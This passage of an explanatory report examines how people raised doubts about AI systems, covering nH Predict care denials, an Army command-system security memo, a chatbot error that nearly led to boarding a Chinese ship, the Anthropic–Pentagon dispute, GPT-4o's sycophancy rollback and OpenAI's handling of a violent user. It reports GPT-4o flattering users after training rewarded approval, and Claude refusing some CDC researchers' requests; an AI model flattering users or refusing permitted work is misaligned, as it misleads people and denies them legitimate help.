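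According to the 2025 ruling, UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict. A year later, in a dispute over documents, the company argued that it had not used the tool before July 2019. The parties still dispute what it used the tool for. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins left that question for later. She ordered UnitedHealth to hand over material on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' judgement, along with the records of its internal AI Review Board. The company must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of its care coordinators going back to November 2017, but not the software's source code.

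The staff records could show whether case managers who extended stays received worse ratings, which interviews with a few former employees cannot establish. However, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that the public will not have access to the documents UnitedHealth hands over. Outsiders may have to wait until they are quoted in a ruling or at trial.

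Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and said the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. In August the two sides were arguing about damages. According to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), one measure of the loss is the extra premium that members paid for a clinician review they did not get. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied that this was more than a year too late.

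### The claimed 90 per cent error rate

According to the court's summary of the complaint, the plaintiffs allege that over 90 per cent of refusals are reversed on appeal. The lawsuit's best-known figure, a 90 per cent error rate for nH Predict, is a less precise version of this claim, which covers only refusals that were appealed. The plaintiffs also state that only 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, according to The Hospitalist. If only two in every 1,000 refusals led to an appeal, a 90 per cent reversal rate would be almost no evidence of how many of the other 998 were wrong.

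The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) provides better data in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. NaviHealth refused 14 per cent of the requests it handled, and the insurers reversed 97 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed. Across all 19 insurers, patients or their doctors appealed 18 per cent of refusals. The complaint's figure of 0.2 per cent is far lower, but it may be a share of all policyholders and not only of those whom the insurer had refused.

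naviHealth refused 140 of every 1,000 requests. If the 18 per cent appeal rate also holds for naviHealth, patients appealed about 25 of those refusals and won about 24. The share of all refusals that were wrong then depends on how many of the 115 unappealed refusals were wrong.

| Assumed share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Resulting share of all refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
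| 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 97% | 97% |

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true figure below 97 per cent. But some patients are too ill or confused to appeal, however strong their case. An independent review of a random sample of unappealed refusals would give a better estimate. Nobody appears to have published one for nH Predict.

A reversal does not always prove an error either, since the patient may have sent new evidence or the insurer may have decided the case was not worth contesting. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of the refusals its members appealed. Either it made many mistakes the first time, or it gave way to almost anyone who objected. In both cases, a patient's chance of care depended heavily on whether somebody appealed.

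None of these figures measures nH Predict. The inspector general counted refusals of admission, while the lawsuit is largely about ending stays that had already begun. One naviHealth employee told STAT that the company had stopped using the software to screen admission requests in the summer of 2023, a year before the inspector general's sample. NaviHealth also refused 73 per cent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 per cent for rehabilitation hospitals, and UnitedHealth has told the court under oath that it does not use the tool for either. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusals of care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, but the company adopted naviHealth's management of that care at the same time as its software. An error rate for nH Predict would compare the days it predicted with the days patients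 turned out to need, but the 1 per cent target made it difficult to observe how many days they needed.

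## The US military: an Army memo, a misidentified ship and the dispute with Anthropic

In three recent cases from the US Department of Defense, the people who raised doubts had very different roles from naviHealth's case managers. A security official assessed a new command system, officials rechecked an analyst's report before acting on it, and a company objected to how the department wanted to use its AI. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and the court papers in the third case use that name.

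### The Army's "very high risk" command system

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's project to combine information from many military systems into one picture for commanders. In July 2025 the Army announced a prototype agreement with a team led by Anduril, a defence technology company (U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025)). Anduril's partners included Palantir, which worked with HCA on the Timpani scheduling software.

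AI is only part of the platform. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), by August 2026 it combined more than 40 applications for tasks such as radio communications, planning, drone operations and tracking units on the battlefield. They run in one interface built around Anduril's Lattice software. The Army wants AI to help commanders make sense of the information from these applications and act on it sooner. Army leaders describe the goal as "human decisions at machine speed" in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

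On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a memo on the prototype's security. Chiulli was also the prototype's authorising official, the person who decides whether the Army can accept a system's security risks. Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes the memo's finding of "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance".

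Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’* lists three main findings: any authorised user could see all the data, whatever their job; the system kept no log of what users did; and several applications from outside suppliers had high-severity security vulnerabilities. Together these made it likely that an adversary could get in and stay unnoticed. The Sunday Guardian quotes Chiulli's conclusion that this "requires the system be treated as very high risk".

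The memo's main findings concern the software the AI runs on, but they matter to anyone who relies on the AI's advice. A tool that summarises enemy positions for a commander depends on the reports it receives. If an intruder altered those reports, the tool might give bad advice while working as its developers intended, and if the system kept no log, investigators would struggle to find out why. Tests on clean data would not reveal this problem.

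Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) made the memo widely known on 3 October, four weeks after Chiulli signed it. Anduril replied that the memo described "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Palantir and Chiulli may both be right, because Chiulli was judging the whole system, including other suppliers' applications. A company might also not count missing safeguards, such as logs and access restrictions, as vulnerabilities.

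Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that staff had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work. If he is right, the Army had probably fixed much of what Chiulli criticised before the criticism became public. But Garciga's own office had assessed the programme, and nobody outside the Army or its suppliers appears to have published a retest.

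Field testing began before the press coverage. On 16 September, 11 days after the memo, soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado fired howitzers in the first exercise with the prototype, and Anduril later said they had fired 26 live missions. A second exercise followed in October, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). Testing a risky prototype on a closed range can be reasonable, because an army should find a prototype's faults during exercises. No published account shows whether Chiulli approved the September exercise or what conditions applied to it.

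The Army moved NGC2 from prototype to delivery in June 2026 (U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026)). Its leaders told Axios that summer that they had considered cybersecurity from the beginning and had excluded suppliers that could not meet the requirements. The exclusions may well reflect what the Army learned from the memo. It is harder to reconcile the claim that leaders considered cybersecurity from the beginning with a prototype that let any authorised user see everything and recorded nothing.

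### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN revealed this on 18 September, citing four anonymous people familiar with the episode (The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026)). Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the underlying intelligence originated, answered CNN's questions.

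An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

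Using AI a second time probably made the mistake harder to catch. An officer who saw a chatbot transcript would have known to be careful, but a report in the usual format looks as if a trained analyst has weighed the evidence, whether or not anyone has. The VA's clinicians faced a similar problem with notes drafted by chat tools, though a nurse is closer to the patient than the ship report's readers were to the original evidence.

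According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials decided to examine the report more carefully. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot confused similar materials or made something up.

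Nobody has published the names, ranks or units of the officials who caught the error, or their reason for looking. If the military always re-examines intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the safeguard worked, though alarmingly late. If the officials checked only because someone felt uneasy, a less suspicious reader might miss the next error. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information about what checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake.

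The episode was a near miss, and no published account describes a new rule, a correction to the tool or any consequence for the analyst. Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

Meanwhile, the department was quickly expanding its use of AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, announced a strategy to put AI models in the hands of three million military and civilian staff. The department later reported that more than 1.3 million people had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. If they had entered 20 million, and one answer in 100,000 contained a mistake that could lead to a dangerous decision, there would have been 200 such mistakes. The real rate may be much lower or higher,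 and one incident reported by CNN is not enough to estimate it.

Speed is the main attraction of these tools, and checking their output uses up some of the time saved. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee that his troops had used AI "bots" during the Iran war to convert top secret intelligence into a lower-level "secret" version within seconds, so that they could share it with drone operators (Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI some military leaders urge caution* (2026)). Comparing each converted text with the original would take a person much longer, but a commander could still require it for the small number of reports that might lead to an armed operation.

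### Anthropic's two objections

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised its concern as a supplier. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts and her findings.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial terms. They permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

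In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Language models can give answers that their developers did not intend, and this is more dangerous when they act without a person supervising each step. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess how the department ran its operations. His objection to autonomous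 weapons would weaken if Claude became much more reliable.

Better models would not resolve Amodei's objection to surveillance, and might strengthen it. He argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For instance, an agency might lawfully obtain thousands of scattered records about each of millions of people, more than any team of analysts could read, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of each person. Amodei also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability problem.

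As the developer, Anthropic knew more than the department about how Claude had performed in training and testing, but less about how the department would use the model, since it could not see military users' prompts. It also had commercial and moral reasons to hold its position, and told the court that giving up these limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Lin reported Anthropic's view of Claude's reliability as the company's belief and did not have to decide whether it was correct. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities".

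### The Pentagon's case

The department mainly argues that the decision belongs to the government, because voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and courts can enforce them, while nobody elected Anthropic. At the February meeting Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

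The department also says it does not want to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. On this view, Anthropic was insisting on contract terms to prevent things that were already illegal or that the department did not intend to do.

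Commanders also have a practical need to know in advance what their equipment will do and whether they may use it. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception. Commanders would not want to make that call during an attack. Even if no call were needed, a supplier and a general may disagree about which uses are allowed, for example over automatic missile defences, which may have to fire faster than a person can decide.

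After Lin's ruling in August, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the department's position, published *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier taking on work critical to a military mission while keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

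Both sides said they did not want killer robots or mass surveillance, but they failed to agree, partly because their assurances covered different things. "Human involvement" could mean that a person approves every target, or only that a person switches on a weapon that then chooses its own targets, so Parnell's statement did not rule out everything Anthropic might have counted as autonomous. He said mass surveillance was illegal, which did not address Amodei's point that some harmful surveillance may be legal. But Anthropic was also asking the department to trust a private company to interpret these terms, and the department saw no reason to do so.

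### The sanctions of early 2026

Hegseth ended the February meeting with an ultimatum. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop the government and its partners from working with it. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which the government can use to make companies supply what it needs for national security. Lin later pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to the country and the other as essential to it.

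Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had dropped Claude or begun to drop it. The VA suspended access to Claude on 3 March.

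Hegseth signed the formal determination that same day, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The determination drew on a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. Michael argued that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that Anthropic might disable or alter during a war. He also wrote that the company had used the talks for publicity, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation that its contract allowed.

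Michael was negotiating with Anthropic while he wrote this assessment. The department's regulations assign the task to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. Lin heard the case about the older law in San Francisco and blocked the measures before her while the suit continued. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the department's order while that case continued. The court reasoned that judges should be slow to manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology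 during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. By then the government had stopped relying on Michael's warning that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot change the department's copy of the model, switch it off or see what users type. It can only supply a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government still worried that Anthropic might deliberately supply a corrupted version. Lin found no evidence that it would, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

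Testing might not expose behaviour that a developer had carefully hidden, so the worry about replacements has some basis, but it applies to every AI supplier. Only the department's distrust set Anthropic apart, and Lin concluded that this distrust came from the company's public criticism. She held that the sanctions were unlawful retaliation for speech, and that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before imposing them. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

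On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the department had "ample support" for seeing Claude's continued use as a national security risk. The two decisions differ largely because they applied different laws.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit majority |
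|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the risk require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Steps the department skipped | Could have changed the outcome | Harmless |
| Reason for the sanctions | Punishment for criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won | The department won |

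The judges also interpreted some of the same events differently. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit took this as part of the evidence that the model might fail to cooperate when lives depended on it. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

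Another dispute concerned a complaint that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a military operation. The appeals court treated the alleged questioning as an assertion that the operation would breach Claude's terms of use. According to Lin, an unnamed executive had made a comment to another supplier, nobody had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department before the sanctions that Anthropic did not object. The department's fear of losing a tool in the middle of a war is reasonable, but on this evidence Anthropic never came close to withdrawing one.

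Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, had said at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic had made a similar point about its own model when it refused to let Claude run autonomous weapons. It concluded that the military should not use Claude for certain tasks, while the department decided not to depend on Claude at all. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent, and Steptoe reports that she would have ruled for Anthropic.

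Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, but the department can use the 2018 law to exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts. Contractors do not have to remove the products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that, in practice, the government needed to win only one of the two cases to put contractors at risk.

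Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

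Michael repeated the department's position on CNBC on 20 November. He complained that Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits that both courts recorded. He may have meant the commercial terms, which are stricter, or what the two limits would rule out in practice.

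### What the official, the analyst and the supplier could do

Chiulli had the strongest position because the Army had made judging the risk part of the job. An authorising official doesn't have to persuade a manager to take an interest, and the Army and its suppliers had reason to fix the flaws before the system spread to more units. The role also meant that Chiulli's warning came with a written rating, which made it harder to dismiss as one person's opinion. Robbie Miller at Uber had written just as bluntly, but he had no say over whether the cars could run.

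The intelligence analyst could have prevented the false report by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest, but it is unclear whether anyone required this. An analyst with doubts can mark a conclusion as uncertain or hold a report back, though both take time, and during a war other people are waiting for the answer. Officials further along could stop the boarding without proving the report wrong, because they needed only enough doubt to delay the operation. They could also still find out how the analyst had produced the report, which helped. A rule that every report must state where AI contributed would make it easier to ask about its use before any aircraft took off.

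Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract, but it had little control over a model that the department already possessed. Its limits on use were contractual promises that were not technically enforced. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. The company could withhold future versions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

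OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of its break with Anthropic, and Amodei told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's safety measures were "safety theater". Amodei was criticising a competitor, and his memo does not establish what OpenAI agreed to. If OpenAI's terms are weaker, Anthropic's refusal changed who supplied the AI without limiting what the military could do with it. The refusal did bring the question before the public and the courts, which an employee's email seldom does.

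Anthropic also had the resources to fight. It told the court that the sanctions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but it had lawyers, other customers and a growing business. In November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Few individuals who object to a system have comparable protection, and that includes Anthropic's own employees when they disagree with the company. On 13 March some employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, acting in a personal capacity.

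## ChatGPT: testers' doubts about an update and reviewers' alarm about a user

OpenAI develops ChatGPT and runs it for the public, so its employees can see far more of how people use the product than Anthropic could see of the military's use of Claude. Some employees test each new version before release, and others read conversations that software has flagged as dangerous. In April 2025 several testers had doubts about an update, but OpenAI released it. Two months later, some of the staff who had read a user's violent messages wanted to warn the police, but the company did not call them. OpenAI has since expressed regret for both decisions.

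### How user feedback entered GPT-4o's training

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it had introduced in ChatGPT a year earlier. The new version was sycophantic, a term that Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* uses for "overly flattering or agreeable" responses. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

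OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains how that feedback reached the model.

OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guidelines for how its models should behave. OpenAI also decides how much each signal counts.

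The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes, including changes to memory and the freshness of the data, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial by itself.

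Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can reply candidly or with flattery.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the main signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Score on user approval | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if approval counts for 10 per cent | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Total if approval counts for 40 per cent | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The main signal always scores the candid reply higher. But once approval has enough weight, the flattering reply gets the higher total, and training pushes the model towards it. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the actual weights.

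### Good results and a vague doubt

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions without live users, and the results generally looked good. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that flattered ordinary people could pass them all.

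The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

Expert testers, who are experienced model designers, also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched because the users in the trial had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

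The live trial was a weak check for flattery because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. A model that had learned to flatter would probably do well. The trial also couldn't show much about harm that takes time to appear, such as the result of acting on bad advice. NaviHealth's length-of-stay target had similarly made its predictions hard to check.

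Test results are easier to check than impressions because other staff can repeat the test, compare the results with last month's and argue about the method. But a test only covers what somebody decided to measure. A tester can notice a fault that nobody thought to test for, but often can't show how large it is or persuade a colleague who didn't notice it. The GPT-4o testers had only a feeling that the model's manner was "slightly off", which might equally have described a harmless change of style.

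OpenAI has not said how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had them about most updates, the remark was a weak warning and stands out now only because this update failed. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results outweigh the vibe checks. That criticism is fair, but OpenAI could also have delayed the launch for a few days to test the doubt, for example by giving both versions the same bad business plans and asking people who didn't know which was which to rate the candour of the replies.

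### The rollback and the new launch rules

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A software company can undo such a mistake quickly if it has kept the old version and is watching for complaints.

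OpenAI then promised to change how it approves updates:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

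The first rule matters most to testers because it gives their doubts a formal place in the decision. OpenAI did not specify who would weigh those doubts against the numbers, or how many testers would have to object. It made these promises within a week of the rollback, before trying them on another launch. The only account of what the testers said comes from the company, though it reflects poorly on the company.

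### The account flagged in June 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young woman in British Columbia who over several days had described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers read the messages, and OpenAI closed the account for breaking its rules on violence. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them children and most of them at her former school, and then killed herself.

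Later that month, The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) revealed that staff had discussed the account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the article, about a dozen employees considered whether to tell the Canadian police. The Standard reports that some of them took the messages as a sign of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

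OpenAI has confirmed part of this, telling the Vancouver Sun that it had considered alerting the authorities but concluded that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI had contacted it after the shooting.

Accounts differ on who recommended what. Lawsuits against the company allege that its safety team recommended a referral and that leaders vetoed it. The Journal made the weaker claim that a group of employees disagreed among themselves. The lawsuits may not be independent of the Journal's reporting. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, notes that the province's complaint relies on the people who spoke to the Journal.

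Some of the suits also allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, controlled the decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called this "absolutely false" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). He said that Lehane had not been involved and that the investigators did not report to him.

### Why OpenAI did not tell the police

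Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February. She wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" based on what it could see in June 2025. OpenAI described its threshold as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic.

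The difference between those descriptions may have mattered. Someone who describes violent scenarios for days but names no place or date could pose a serious risk without having typed out a plan, and so fit one description but not the other. The company seems to have come to see this as a weakness. O'Leary wrote in her letter that it had since changed its criteria so that a user need not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack, and that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

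| Date | When OpenAI would tell the police |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others; the company looked for "credible and imminent planning" |
| August 2025, published rule | It "may" refer a user if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others |
| By February 2026 | Imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not discussed a target, means or time; outside experts help with hard cases |
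| April 2026, published rule | Much the same criteria, but the company says that it does notify the police when a case meets them |

The August rule comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) and the April rule from its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). O'Leary dated the change in criteria only to "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer repeated questions about exactly when it made the change. The date matters because, if OpenAI relaxed the criteria before the shooting, it could have reviewed the accounts it had closed under the old criteria and found the shooter's. O'Leary's letter does not mention such a review.

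Closing the account also meant that OpenAI could no longer see what the user was typing there, and it stopped her only until she opened a second account. The company has a system for catching people who return after a ban, but it found the second account only after the police had named her. Reviewers could cut a dangerous person off from ChatGPT, but nobody in Canada would have learned about her without a referral.

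Canada's privacy law doesn't require companies to report troubling behaviour, according to Global News. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI's privacy policy at the time allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. OpenAI (2025) also has rules for handing over data when the police ask for it, including in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but the police did not know about the account and so could not ask.

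### The case against reporting more users

In August 2025, two months after OpenAI closed the account, the public complained that the company reported too much. OpenAI had disclosed in a new post that its staff might pass violent conversations to the police, and Noor Al-Sibai wrote on the technology site Futurism that people were incensed.

The first objection is privacy. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, added that companies such as OpenAI already hold vast amounts of sensitive information and that compulsory reporting would make surveillance worse. People who expect to be reported may also stop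 confiding in ChatGPT, including those it might have steered towards help. In August 2025, OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring users who were at risk of harming only themselves.

False reports are also a problem, as they are with sepsis alerts, but attackers are far rarer than patients with sepsis. If 50 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users were planning an attack, a procedure that caught 40 of them and wrongly reported only one in 100,000 of the others would still report about 5,000 innocent people to the police. Fewer than one report in a hundred would concern a real attacker, and the police have limited time to work out which ones.

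A false report can also endanger the person reported. Briefly's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, which excerpts Al-Sibai's article, presents the argument that armed officers with little training in calming people down can make a mental health crisis worse. It cites the case of a man killed by police in 2025 during a crisis linked to his use of AI. A malicious person could type threats in someone else's name to send the police to that person's home.

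These are good reasons not to report everyone the software flags, but they count for less in the June 2025 case. Trained staff had read the messages in context, some of them thought the messages were dangerous, and the company had judged them serious enough for a ban. Requiring a referral in cases like that would affect far fewer people. The number would depend on how often OpenAI's reviewers have had the same argument about someone who went on to harm nobody, and O'Leary's letter includes no figures on that.

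It is also uncertain what a referral would have achieved. Particle News, an aggregator of press reports, mentions earlier police welfare checks and a temporary seizure of weapons. If that is right, the police might have taken a warning more seriously because they already knew of her, or they might have concluded that they had done what they could. David Eby, then the premier of British Columbia, said the shooting "could have been prevented", but no public evidence shows whether he was right.

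### Ottawa's response

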